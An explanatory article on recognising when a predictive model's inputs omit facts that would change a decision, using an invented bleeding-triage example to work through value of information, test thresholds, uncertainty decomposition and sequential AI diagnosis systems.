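# Recognising when a model's inputs omit decision-relevant information

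## What it means for an input to omit decision-relevant information

Predictive models used in medicine, finance, education and public services take a description of a case, such as a patient's blood pressure and laboratory results, and return a prediction, usually a probability. Someone then uses the prediction to choose between a few options, such as admitting the patient or sending them home. The description is never complete. Most of what it leaves out would not change the choice, but occasionally a single missing fact would reverse it, and the prediction looks the same in both cases.

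X denotes the observed inputs, meaning everything the model receives about a case, and Y denotes the outcome. Z is an omitted variable, a fact that bears on the outcome but is absent from X. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) use Z for both quantities that somebody could have measured and quantities that no one can observe with acceptable effort. For example, a doctor may be able to learn whether a patient takes blood thinners by asking a single question. An ulcer that is bleeding again is a hidden state, a true condition that doctors know only through partial and noisy signs such as pulse and blood pressure.

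Many models first compress X into a representation, an internal encoding of perhaps a few dozen numbers, and then compute the prediction from it. This compression may discard some of the information in X.

### Bleeding patients with identical records

The following example is invented, with round numbers for easy arithmetic. A hospital uses a model to help decide which patients with gastrointestinal bleeding to admit. One group of patients have exactly the same record. Of these, 20% take blood thinners, which the record does not show. The risk of needing urgent intervention is 50% for the takers and 5% for everyone else. The model receives only the record, so the best it can do is the average:

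0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.14

Sending home a patient who needs intervention carries a loss of 9 units, and admitting one who does not carries a loss of 1. For a patient with risk p, the expected loss is 9p for discharge and 1 − p for admission. The two are equal at p = 0.10, so the hospital should admit anyone whose risk exceeds 10%.

| Patients | Share | Risk | Expected loss from admission | Expected loss from discharge |
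|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take blood thinners | 20% | 50% | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| Do not | 80% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| All, with the fact unknown | 100% | 14% | 0.86 | 1.26 |

If the hospital doesn't know which patients take blood thinners, it admits everyone, at an expected loss of 0.86 per patient. Knowing this lets it admit only those who do, which reduces the expected loss to 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.46, so the information is worth 0.40 per patient.

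A standard accuracy check would find no defect in the model in this example. The model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom it assigns a 14% risk, 14% do need intervention, but each patient's actual risk is either higher or lower than 14%.

The saving comes entirely from the patients who do not take blood thinners, because the hospital admits the takers either way. If only 5% of the group took blood thinners, the average risk would be 7.25% and the hospital would send everyone home, including the one patient in twenty who had even odds of needing urgent intervention. Knowing who takes blood thinners would then be worth 0.20 per patient, all of it from admitting the takers. Whether an omission leads to waste or to danger therefore depends on whether the average risk is above or below the threshold.

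### When a fact is worth knowing

The 0.40 is an example of the value of information, the expected reduction in loss from learning a fact before acting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the lowest expected loss achievable without a signal minus the lowest achievable with it. This value is never negative, because a decision-maker who makes the best possible use of a signal can always ignore it. But in the paper's model, people who treat an AI recommendation as independent of evidence they already hold count the shared evidence twice, and an informative recommendation can then make their decisions worse.

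A signal's practical value is what it adds to the information the decision-maker already has. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. They ask how much better the choice could be if a further signal, such as the temperature, were added to the information already reflected in the person's decisions. The improvement may be small because the signal has little to do with rain or because the person already uses it. To estimate the improvement, they train one predictor with the signal and one without, take the best action under each, and average the difference in payoff. This requires cases in which somebody recorded the signal, so the method cannot estimate the value of a fact that no data set contains.

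Facts can also be more useful together than separately. Amin and colleagues describe a very rare disease that warrants treatment only if its probability exceeds some threshold. A clinician's bedside observations may not raise the probability enough on their own, and neither may an AI system's reading of the laboratory results, but the two combined would. Testing candidate facts one at a time can therefore miss a pair that would change the decision.

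Information is decision-relevant if at least one of its possible values would change the best action. This is a stricter condition than being predictive. Suppose another unrecorded fact, such as family history, split the same bleeding patients into 20% with a risk of 22% and 80% with a risk of 12%. The average is still 14%. A model that received this fact would make more accurate predictions, but both risks are above 10%, so the hospital would still admit everyone, the loss would stay at 0.86, and the fact would have no value for this decision. Relevance also depends on the loss assigned to each kind of error. If the loss from a missed case were 4 units instead of 9, the threshold would rise to 20%, the two groups would fall on opposite sides of it, and knowing the family history would reduce the expected loss by 0.02 per patient.

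The usual measures of a risk score's performance can miss large changes in individual patients' estimated risks near a decision threshold. English guidelines recommend considering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, when a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 10%. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) used the records of 3.8 million patients. They started with the variables of QRISK2, the score then in use, then added further risk factors, calendar time and region, and handled missing values differently. Of the women whose risk the starting model put between 9% and 10%, 95% had risks between 4.4% and 16.3% under the fullest model. For men, the range was 4.6% to 15.8%. Across the models, the concordance index, which is the probability that the higher-risk patient of a random pair has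 the event sooner, stayed between 0.86 and 0.87.

Calendar time contributed most to the spread, through a long decline in cardiovascular disease, so the spread doesn't cleanly measure the effect of omitting facts about patients. It does show that models with nearly the same overall performance can recommend different treatment for the same person. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* reports a similar result for the successor score. The score's versions performed alike across the population, but for a patient with one of the newly added conditions, counting that condition could decide whether they took treatment.

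### Four ways a fact can be absent

The blood-thinner fact could be absent for several reasons, and the reason determines what anyone can do about it.

Sometimes a piece of information is not recorded for any patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a widely used triage score for upper gastrointestinal bleeding, has no input for blood thinners. Mohammadyari, Aflak and colleagues (2025), in *Risk stratification and scoring systems in upper and lower gastrointestinal bleeding*, list its inputs as blood pressure, pulse, urea, haemoglobin, liver disease, heart failure, black stools and fainting. Yet bleeding may be more severe in patients who take blood thinners, as Eid, Naguib and colleagues (2026) note in *Characteristics, Risk Stratification, and Outcomes of Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding*. The score is not necessarily a poor one for these patients, since the recorded signs may already reflect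 much of the severity. In a cohort of 89 patients on these drugs, Eid and colleagues found that it predicted renewed bleeding fairly well. When a field is missing for everyone, it is impossible to tell from the data alone how much it would have added. Pate and colleagues had the same problem with diet and physical activity, which their database lacked.

**The fact is recorded for other patients but not for this one.** Here the training data show how the fact relates to the outcome, and the blank is visible if the software preserves it, which it often does not. When a patient's cholesterol or blood pressure is missing, the QRISK calculator fills in an average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity and returns a score as usual. That average looks like a measurement but adds no information about the patient, because it is computed from inputs the model already had.

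**The input contains the information, but the representation loses it.** *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) points out that low-dimensional representations can lose information about recorded variables that influence both treatment and outcome, and so bias estimates of the treatment's effect. *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* (Cao, 2026) describes one way this happens. A common kind of network learns to compress a record into a few numbers and then reconstruct it from them. A diagnosis that few patients have contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction error, so the network can drop it, however much it matters for treatment.

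Cao simulated patient records with 61 variables and estimated how much of a treatment's effect ran through an early response to it. One variable was a code that 10% of patients carried, which affected the treatment, the early response, and the final outcome. When the representation of the records lost this code, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 38% of runs with 1,000 patients but only about 2% of runs with 3,000, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong answer. Restoring the code, along with two laboratory values, raised coverage to about 96%. The same loss barely changed the estimate of the treatment's total effect, so a representation can be adequate for one question and useless for another.

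Cao tests for this kind of absence directly by comparing predictions made from the representation alone with predictions made from the representation plus the raw inputs. If adding the raw inputs improves the predictions, the representation has lost useful information. In the simulation with the moderately strong code, the test flagged a loss in every run, while reconstruction error gave no useful warning. Finding no improvement is weaker evidence, because it does not prove that nothing was lost. The test also cannot detect a variable that was never in the raw inputs.

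**Another person may have the missing information.** A doctor may have heard from a patient's daughter that the patient takes blood thinners. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives conversations with patients as the standard case of information that an expert has and an algorithm does not. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) describes child-maltreatment hotlines, where a risk model uses administrative data while the call worker hears the caller. To supply what the model lacks, the person needs to know what it lacks. Holstein and colleagues cite interviews in which call workers were unsure which information the model had. In their experiment, 664 people predicted house prices with a model's help. Prompts about the features the model lacked changed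 how participants combined its output with other information, but did not make their predictions more accurate.

### Why no score computed from the inputs can close the gap

A score computed from X is a function of X, so if two patients have identical records, x₁ = x₂, they get the same score, f(x₁) = f(x₂), whatever f may be. As Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) write in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, "no function can distinguish patients who are observationally indistinguishable." This holds for a simple checklist and for the largest neural network, and also for a confidence estimate or a detector of unusual inputs, because those are functions of X too. A model with a random component may give the two patients different scores, but it draws both from the same distribution, so the difference carries no information about Z. More training data would make the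 14% estimate more precise, but the model still couldn't separate the takers from other patients with the same record.

Real patients seldom have identical records. When Alur and colleagues grouped 2,893 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding by the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, they got 669 groups, most with only a few patients. With a hundred fields, nearly every record would be unique. But a unique record still omits the blood thinners if none of the hundred fields contains any information about them. The correct risk for such a record x is still an average over the possible values of Z, weighted by how likely each is given x.

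Sometimes X contains some evidence about Z. A recorded heart-rhythm disorder, for example, makes it more likely that the patient takes blood thinners, and a good model will raise its estimate accordingly. The limit then applies to the remaining uncertainty about Z.

A system subject to this limit can still recognise that a question is worth asking. A rule could flag every patient in the example and prompt the staff to ask about blood thinners, which would be worthwhile whenever the burden of asking is less than 0.40 units. That rule is a function of X and treats all the patients alike. It is useful because whoever wrote it had learned, from somewhere other than the record, that blood thinners matter and that the record omits them.

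Detection must therefore draw on evidence outside the single input. If doctors who have spoken to the patients admit some and discharge others with identical records, and their choices predict who later needs intervention, the doctors are using information the record lacks. Traces of how staff recorded the data, such as a clotting test ordered in the middle of the night, can also help. During training, a research data set linked to pharmacy records can show how much risk differs among patients with identical records, even if the deployed model never receives the pharmacy records.

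Later outcomes reveal an omission only when someone connects them to a further fact, for example by reviewing the charts of patients who came back. Without that fact, a group in which 14% of patients need intervention looks the same whether every patient's risk was 14% or some had a 50% risk and the rest 5%. The remaining way to detect an omission is to know what such a case should contain. A pharmacist who expects a medication list for every bleeding patient will notice if it is missing, before any outcome is known.

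## Acting, testing or waiting when the patient's state is hidden

After noticing that a fact is missing, a doctor still has to decide what to do. If the record has no medication list, the doctor can look for one, order a test, watch the patient for a few hours, or act on what is already there. Each option has drawbacks, and the basic calculations for choosing among them are decades old.

### The threshold model

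*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) starts from the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor can withhold treatment, treat at once, or test and use the result to decide.

Without a test, the choice depends on the probability p that the patient has the disease, the net benefit B of treating a patient who has it, and the net harm H of treating one who does not. Treating is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, or equivalently when p is greater than H / (B + H). In the bleeding example, admission counts as treatment, B is 9 and H is 1, so the threshold is the 10% found earlier.

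Now suppose the hospital has a quick test for whether a patient needs urgent intervention. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it is positive in 90% of the patients who need intervention. Its specificity is also 90%, so it is negative in 90% of those who do not. It costs 0.1 units, and repeating it gives the same answer, so each patient has it at most once. The hospital admits the patients who test positive and sends the others home. The expected loss is the cost of the test, plus 9 units for each patient it misses, plus 1 unit for each false alarm:

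0.1 + 0.1 × 9p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p

Sending everyone home has an expected loss of 9p, which exceeds the expected loss from testing, 0.2 + 0.8p, when p is above 0.2 / 8.2, or 2.4%. Admitting everyone has an expected loss of 1 − p, which exceeds the loss from testing when p is below 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%. Pauker and Kassirer call the lower figure the testing threshold and the upper one the test-treatment threshold. The hospital should test when p is 14%, because that lies between the two thresholds. Its expected loss is 0.31 per patient, against 0.86 for admitting everyone.

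For a test with sensitivity s, specificity c and cost k, the same steps give:

testing threshold = (k + 1 − c) / (9s + 1 − c)

test-treatment threshold = (c − k) / (c + 9(1 − s))

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.1 | 2.4% | 44% |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 1.2% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.5 | 7.3% | 22% |
| 70% | 70% | 0.1 | 6.1% | 18% |
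| 99% | 90% | 0.1 | 2.2% | 81% |
| 90% | 99% | 0.1 | 1.4% | 47% |

A higher test cost raises the lower threshold for testing and reduces the upper one. At a cost of 0.72, the two meet at 10%, and testing is not worthwhile for any patient. Better sensitivity mostly raises the upper threshold, because the danger of testing high-risk patients is that they may be sent home after a false negative. Better specificity mostly reduces the lower threshold, where false alarms are the main problem.

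The row with a cost of zero is the most useful for recognising when information matters, because it shows that even a free test is pointless when the patient's risk is below 1.2% or above 50%. A patient at 50% who tests negative still has a 10% risk, which is the admission threshold, so above 50% the hospital would admit whatever the result. The same thing happens with real tests. Suppose an exercise test would put the probability of heart disease at 98% if abnormal and 76% if normal. A doctor who would treat at 76% has no reason to order the test, even though it would change the probability a good deal.

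### Sequences of decisions, and waiting as a test

After a test, the doctor uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the patient needs intervention, and bases the next decision on the new value. The doctor divides how often the result occurs in patients who need intervention by how often it occurs in those who do not, then multiplies the prior odds by that ratio. Here the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, for a positive result and 1/9 for a negative one. A risk of 14% means odds of 14 to 86, so a positive test raises the risk to 59% and a negative one lowers it to 1.8%.

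The value of a missing fact also depends on what else the hospital can find out, and when. Without the test, knowing who takes blood thinners was worth 0.40 per patient. If the hospital can test but asks about blood thinners first, it admits the takers untested, because their 50% risk is above the upper threshold, and tests everyone else. This lowers the expected loss from 0.312 to 0.292, so asking is now worth only 0.02. If the hospital asks after testing, the answer is worth nothing, because a taker who tests negative is exactly at the 10% threshold and every other combination falls clearly on one side of it. These figures assume that the test is equally accurate in both groups.

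The general model for such problems is a partially observable Markov decision process, which has a hidden state that may change over time, a set of actions, and observations that depend on the state. The decision-maker cannot see the state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state, called a belief, and updates it after every action and observation. The best action minimises the immediate loss plus the expected future loss, assuming the best actions are taken from then on. Ordering a test can therefore be right even though it does not treat the patient. The threshold model is the simplest case, with two states and one opportunity to test.

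The theory is hard to apply because it needs many probabilities. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, trace expert-level systems of this type to a 1968 program for kidney disease, followed by others for pathology and trauma. Few hospitals adopted them, largely because experts had to supply the probability of each finding in each disease.

Waiting fits the same model. A disease that progresses often becomes easier to recognise, so a second look tomorrow is a kind of test. Its main drawback is delay, which harms only the patients who are actually ill. Suppose the hospital can send a patient home with a booked review the next morning. The review adds a loss of 0.02 and is as accurate as the quick test, but the delay adds a loss of 1 unit for anyone who needed intervention. The expected loss is 0.12 + 1.8p. Immediate discharge is then best below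 a risk of 1.7%, the booked review from 1.7% to 8%, the immediate test from 8% to 44%, and admission above that. Patients who do not take blood thinners have a risk of 5%, so they should come back in the morning.

Waiting helps only if the review takes place. If nobody books it, or nobody has decided which finding would lead to admission, waiting is equivalent to discharge and has an expected loss of 9p.

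### Possibilities that nobody has listed

Updating a belief only moves probability among the possibilities already under consideration. Mandell's *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* describes diagnosis as generating hypotheses from the patient's complaint and basic details, then accepting or rejecting them by testing. If the clinician's initial hypotheses don't include the true condition, the clinician may never order the tests that would reveal it.

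Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives. Nori and colleagues argue that exam-style cases can hide it, because the question already contains all the relevant findings. They saw something similar in language models that had to request findings themselves. Weaker models considered fewer diagnoses, so they never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the others. As a result, they spent little on tests but often got the diagnosis wrong.

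In one of their cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and gave the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of tests and visits. A version of o3 that had to maintain an explicit list of hypotheses considered poisons available in the hospital in its first round. It asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a toxic-alcohol test supported the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795. The developers identified this pattern by reading cases in which the two versions disagreed, so the case illustrates premature closure in a model. It does not measure how often doctors make the same mistake.

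Some of the missing possibilities are circumstances in the patient's life rather than diseases. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, describes the physician Saul Weiner's work on contextual red flags, which are things patients say or do that may point to a circumstance that would change their care. For example, a man whose asthma is getting worse might mention that he has lost his job. If he can no longer afford his inhaler, a stronger prescription will not help him.

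According to Weiner, doctors are trained to classify a patient's condition so that research evidence applies to it, and they do this well. They get much less training in adapting care to a patient's circumstances, where "you don't really know what you're searching for." This is even harder for hospital doctors, who are often meeting the patient for the first time. Weiner's team set up a randomised trial of a course that teaches final-year medical students to go back to the patient when they sense that they are missing information.

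A doctor cannot calculate the value of a fact nobody has thought of, but a follow-up question takes so little effort that it can be worth asking even if it rarely reveals anything important. In the bleeding example, admitting a patient on blood thinners who would otherwise have been discharged saves 4 units. If the burden of asking is 0.04 units per patient, finding one such patient in every hundred is enough to offset it.

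### How an algorithm chooses what to find out

An algorithm can do the same for any named feature whose value is unknown. It estimates how likely each possible value is given the record, calculates the value of information as in the blood-thinner example, and subtracts the cost of finding out. The simplest rule is to acquire the feature with the largest net value, update the prediction, and repeat until no remaining feature is worth its cost.

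This rule accounts for only one step ahead, so it can stop testing too early. Suppose a bleeding patient has a risk of 1% and two different tests are available, each with 90% sensitivity and specificity. Their errors are independent, and each test adds 0.02 to the loss. One positive result raises the risk only to 8.3%, so the patient goes home regardless, the one-step value of either test is zero, and the rule orders neither. Two positive results, however, raise the risk to 45%. The expected loss is 0.049 per patient if all such patients get the first test, only those who test positive get the second, and those positive on both are admitted. It is 0.090 if all are discharged without testing.

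Scoring features separately can also lead an algorithm to collect more than it needs, if it scores several at once and then collects all those that score well. The blood-thinner question is worth 0.40 on its own and the quick test 0.55, but together they are worth only 0.57 because they provide largely the same information. Scoring every combination would avoid both errors, but twenty unknown features have more than a million combinations.

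### Records in which a zero may mean "never checked"

All of this assumes that the algorithm can identify which features are missing, but medical records often don't show this. Many models represent each diagnosis as 1 if the record contains it and 0 if it does not, so a zero may mean that the patient doesn't have the condition or that nobody checked for it. *Collecting data when missingness is unknown* (Wu, Dahlem and colleagues, 2023) calls this latent missingness and cites a finding that doctors were less likely to document severe sepsis in patients who were less ill.

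The method assumes that nobody can retrain the model and that the budget for checking zeros is fixed. A check could be a check-up, a laboratory test or a review of the patient's chart. The benefit of checking a zero depends on whether the true value is 1, how much the prediction would then change, and how much that change would reduce the model's error. Only the change in the prediction can be computed without knowing the truth, so the method ranks zeros by the size of that change.

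Wu and colleagues score each unverified zero with a Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a feature's effect on the prediction over every order in which the features could change. Switching one zero to 1 and measuring the change in the prediction would be simpler, but that change may depend on other unverified zeros. If two abnormal laboratory results affect the prediction only when they occur together, for example, switching either one alone does nothing. The method varies only the unverified zeros and leaves confirmed diagnoses as they are. A standard optimisation procedure then picks the set of checks with the highest total score that fits the budget.

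They tested it on hospital records, using 39 features to predict three outcomes. For 500 patients with many recorded conditions, they hid a large share of the positive values and let each method choose the order in which to reveal them. They measured how much the model's ability to rank patients by risk improved, averaged over the whole course of checking.

| Order of checking | Death or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours | Return to the emergency department within 72 hours | Transfer to intensive care within 12 hours |
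|---|---|---|---|
| One zero at a time | 48% | 55% | 60% |
| Standard Shapley value | 50% | 59% | 56% |
| Shapley value over unverified zeros only | 74% | 91% | 80% |

*Extra improvement compared with checking in random order.*

The result is encouraging, but the test was artificial because the researchers created the gaps themselves, hiding on average at least half of each feature's positive values. Their score treats every unverified zero as a hidden 1, which is reasonable when most conditions go unrecorded but misleading when few do. The score would rank a rare disease with a large effect above a common one that staff often forget to record. Wu and colleagues suggest multiplying each score by the probability that the zero is wrong, which a hospital could estimate from population disease rates.

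Another problem is that the score measures how much the prediction changes, regardless of whether the decision does. Finding a diagnosis that raises a patient's predicted risk from 40% to 70% scores far higher than finding one that raises it from 8% to 12%. If the admission threshold is 10%, only the second finding changes whether the patient is admitted.

### An AI system that has to ask for its evidence

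Most medical AI examines all of a patient's symptoms and results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Microsoft's MAI-DxO starts with almost no information about the patient and has to request the rest. Microsoft published a study of it in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The 2025 preprint by Nori and colleagues describes the design.

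The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI system first receives two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file releases a finding only in response to a specific request. Another model marks the diagnosis against a rubric written by doctors, and the researchers add up the price of the tests and visits.

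The gatekeeper originally answered "Not Available" when the published case did not mention a test. This turned out to be a clue that the person or system asking was on the wrong track, so the researchers changed the gatekeeper to invent a plausible result consistent with the case. The change removes the clue, but it also means that every reasonable question gets an answer, which does not happen with real patients and records.

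MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. The first lists the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second picks the tests that best distinguish between them, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. The fourth tracks costs, and the fifth checks the work for errors. The panel commits to a diagnosis only when its certainty passes a threshold.

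According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the version of the system described in *Science* diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases correctly. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version tuned to save money scored 81% on the difficult cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with.

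These differences are large, and the emergency cases partly answer the objection that the preprint used only cases chosen for their difficulty. However, the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would send many of these patients to specialists. The preprint's difficult cases included nobody who was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not show how often the system finds a disease that isn't there, which matters for a system whose strength is requesting more information. The simulation also does not show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments.

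The panel reduced o3's costs more clearly than it improved its accuracy. In the preprint, o3 alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly at an average cost of $7,850, while o3 with the panel and no budget limit diagnosed 81.9% correctly at $4,735. The gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the saving was. A strong model already asked for enough to reach most diagnoses, and the panel mainly stopped it from buying evidence it did not need. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel.

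### When the signs disagree

More evidence does not always make a decision easier. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, studied intensive-care patients who seemed comfortable but whose blood pressure had been dangerously low for more than five minutes in the past hour. These patients reported no pain and were not agitated or deeply sedated. The task was to predict whether their organ function would get substantially worse within 12 hours. Half of the 1,000 test cases did get worse, so guessing would be right half the time.

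Three open-weight language models received all 22 features at once, and none did much better than guessing. OpenAI's GPT-OSS correctly identified 20% of the patients who got worse and 83% of those who didn't, whereas LLaDA correctly identified 94% and 7%, respectively. Having the models vote or debate did not help.

In CARE, the researchers' own system, a local model starts with the patient's bedside state and seven objective measurements, then chooses whether to retrieve others, such as lactate or urine output. GPT-5 provides guidance on how such evidence should change the assessment without receiving the patient's values, which protects privacy. The best version caught 52% and cleared 57%, for an average of 54.6%, compared with 51.6% for GPT-OSS alone. The standard errors on these averages are about 1.6 and 1.2 points, respectively, so the improvement is tentative.

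A random forest, an older machine-learning method that learns from labelled cases, reached 60.7% on the same data. The language models had no such training, so part of their difficulty was in weighing the evidence. But 60.7% is also low, probably because the 22 features often lack the information needed to settle the conflict. A system that can retrieve only those features cannot get that information by reasoning longer. Someone would have to examine the patient again or order a new test.

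### What should trigger a question

The value of more information depends on how much it reduces the expected loss, so the common design in which a system requests it when confidence is low can test the wrong patients. In the bleeding example, the model's risk estimate for patients who take blood thinners is 50%, so its confidence is as low as it can be. The quick test is still not worthwhile for them, because its expected loss is 0.60, compared with 0.50 for admission. For the other patients the estimate is 5%, so the model's confidence that a patient needs no intervention is 95%. The test is worthwhile for them because it cuts the expected loss from 0.45 to 0.24.

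A rule that tests whenever the model is less than 80% sure would make the wrong decision for both groups. It would also leave the original group, at 14%, untested, even though testing that group saves 0.55 per patient.

A better rule is to ask when the answer is likely enough to change the action that asking is worthwhile. Besides a confidence score, a designer therefore has to give the system the available actions and their losses, a list of facts it could still obtain, and an estimate of how much each fact would change the estimated risk.

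## What uncertainty estimates show about omitted variables

A designer who has no list of obtainable facts may rely on the model's own uncertainty estimate instead. Researchers usually divide this uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty, often called irreducible, is the spread of outcomes that remains among cases with identical observed inputs. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, which more training data usually reduces. The standard methods count the effect of an omitted fact as aleatoric, so uncertainty that one question to the patient would remove appears irreducible.

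### Predicted spread and disagreement

The usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of outcomes the model predicts. If the outcome is 1 for a patient who needs intervention and 0 for one who does not, a predicted risk of 14% implies a variance of 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.1204. For a numerical outcome, such as tomorrow's blood pressure, a network can output both a mean and a variance. The estimate is high when similar training cases had different outcomes.

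Developers estimate epistemic uncertainty by comparing several models that all fit the training data. A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Bayesian methods assign a probability to every possible setting of the weights and use the data to update these probabilities. The exact calculation is infeasible for a large network, so developers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs one network several times, switching off a random part of it each time, and compares the outputs. The models' outputs tend to differ most where training cases are scarce, because many different models fit the data equally well there.

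Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, compare the two parts to two groups of doctors. In one group, every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis. In the other, the doctors make highly contradictory diagnoses. The total variance is the sum of the two parts:

total variance = average of the models' predicted variances + variance of the models' predictions

If every model in an ensemble predicts a 14% risk, the total variance of the outcome is 0.1204, and none of it comes from disagreement between the models. If half predict 4% and half predict 24%, the total is still 0.1204, but 0.0100 of it comes from disagreement and the other 0.1104 is the average variance under each model's own prediction. The average prediction is 14% in both cases, but only in the second might more training data resolve the uncertainty, by showing which prediction is right.

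### "Irreducible" depends on what the model receives

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show that the split between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the inputs. In their example, two classes overlap when plotted on one feature, so a case in the overlap could belong to either. Adding a second feature separates the classes and removes the uncertainty. Heiss and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month. When a model receives only price and floor area, there is a lot of apparent noise in the outcomes, but the location of the house explains much of it.

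Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding features lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. A hospital with few past cases could add a useful field and still get less reliable predictions.

Researchers disagree about what to call the part of the spread that an unrecorded feature would explain. Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as all the variance that remains given X, which includes this part. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025), about Google's Borg computing clusters, calls uncertainty aleatoric only if it would remain given the full state of the world, so it counts the effect of unobserved features as epistemic.

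*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proposes avoiding the dispute by asking what resource would reduce a given uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) similarly separates uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that only a richer kind of data could. For the bleeding patients, a medication list would be the richer kind of data.

### How much of the variance comes from the omitted fact

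Gruber and colleagues give an exact formula for what an omission adds:

Var(Y|x) = average of Var(Y|x, Z) + average of bias(x, Z)²

The averages are over the possible values of Z, weighted by how common each value is among cases with inputs x. The bias is the expected outcome given x and Z minus the expected outcome given x alone.

In the bleeding example, the variance is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 for patients who take blood thinners and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the others. Their weighted average is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.0475 = 0.0880. The biases are 0.50 − 0.14 = 0.36 and 0.05 − 0.14 = −0.09, and the weighted average of their squares is 0.20 × 0.1296 + 0.80 × 0.0081 = 0.0324. The two averages add up to the model's variance of 0.1204, so about 27% of that variance comes from the omitted fact.

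The model's output does not reveal this percentage. The table shows four hypothetical situations in which a perfectly calibrated model would give the same 14% risk and variance of 0.1204.

| What the record omits | Variance that would remain | Variance due to the omission | Share due to the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 0.1204 | 0 | 0% |
| Family history (risks of 22% and 12%) | 0.1188 | 0.0016 | 1% |
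| Blood thinners (risks of 50% and 5%) | 0.0880 | 0.0324 | 27% |
| A fact that settles the outcome | 0 | 0.1204 | 100% |

The estimate is also wrong for each kind of patient. It is less than half the true variance for patients who take blood thinners and about two and a half times too large for the others. Gruber and colleagues prove that leaving out a fact that affects the outcome always makes the variance estimate too high for some cases and can make it too low for others. With a yes-or-no outcome, an error in the variance usually comes with an error in the prediction, because a single probability determines both.

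When the outcome is a number, a fact can affect the spread of outcomes without changing their average. For instance, readings from a faulty monitor might be right on average but widely scattered. Even if the record included the monitor's identity, a model would not learn to use it in ordinary training, because doing so does not improve the predictions.

Understating the variance is most dangerous when few patients take blood thinners. If only 5% of the group take them, the average risk is 7.25%, so the hospital sends everyone home. The model's estimated variance is 0.067, but the true variance for the patients on blood thinners is nearly four times that. A rule that sends the cases with the highest estimated variance to a doctor would select the group at 14% risk before this one, even though the hospital already admits that group.

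### Why more data and larger ensembles do not help

Suppose each model in an ensemble is trained on its own sample of 100 patients with this record. Their risk estimates will typically differ from 14% by about 3.5 percentage points. With 10,000 patients each, the typical difference is about a third of a point. Adding more models would only give a more precise measurement of this small spread. The risk for patients who take blood thinners is still 36 points above the prediction, and the models' estimates are close together because they have all converged on the same average. Models can also converge on the same biased estimate of a treatment's effect when the records omit why doctors gave it.

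More flexible models do not solve the problem either. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that with very flexible methods, such as deep neural networks, it is safe to assume that the best available model is close to the truth, if the other assumptions hold. Gruber and colleagues object that this presumes the data contain every relevant feature, measured without error. Hüllermeier and Waegeman are referring to the average outcome for each record, whereas Gruber and colleagues are referring to the outcome given every relevant fact.

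### When the model misses a pattern in its own inputs

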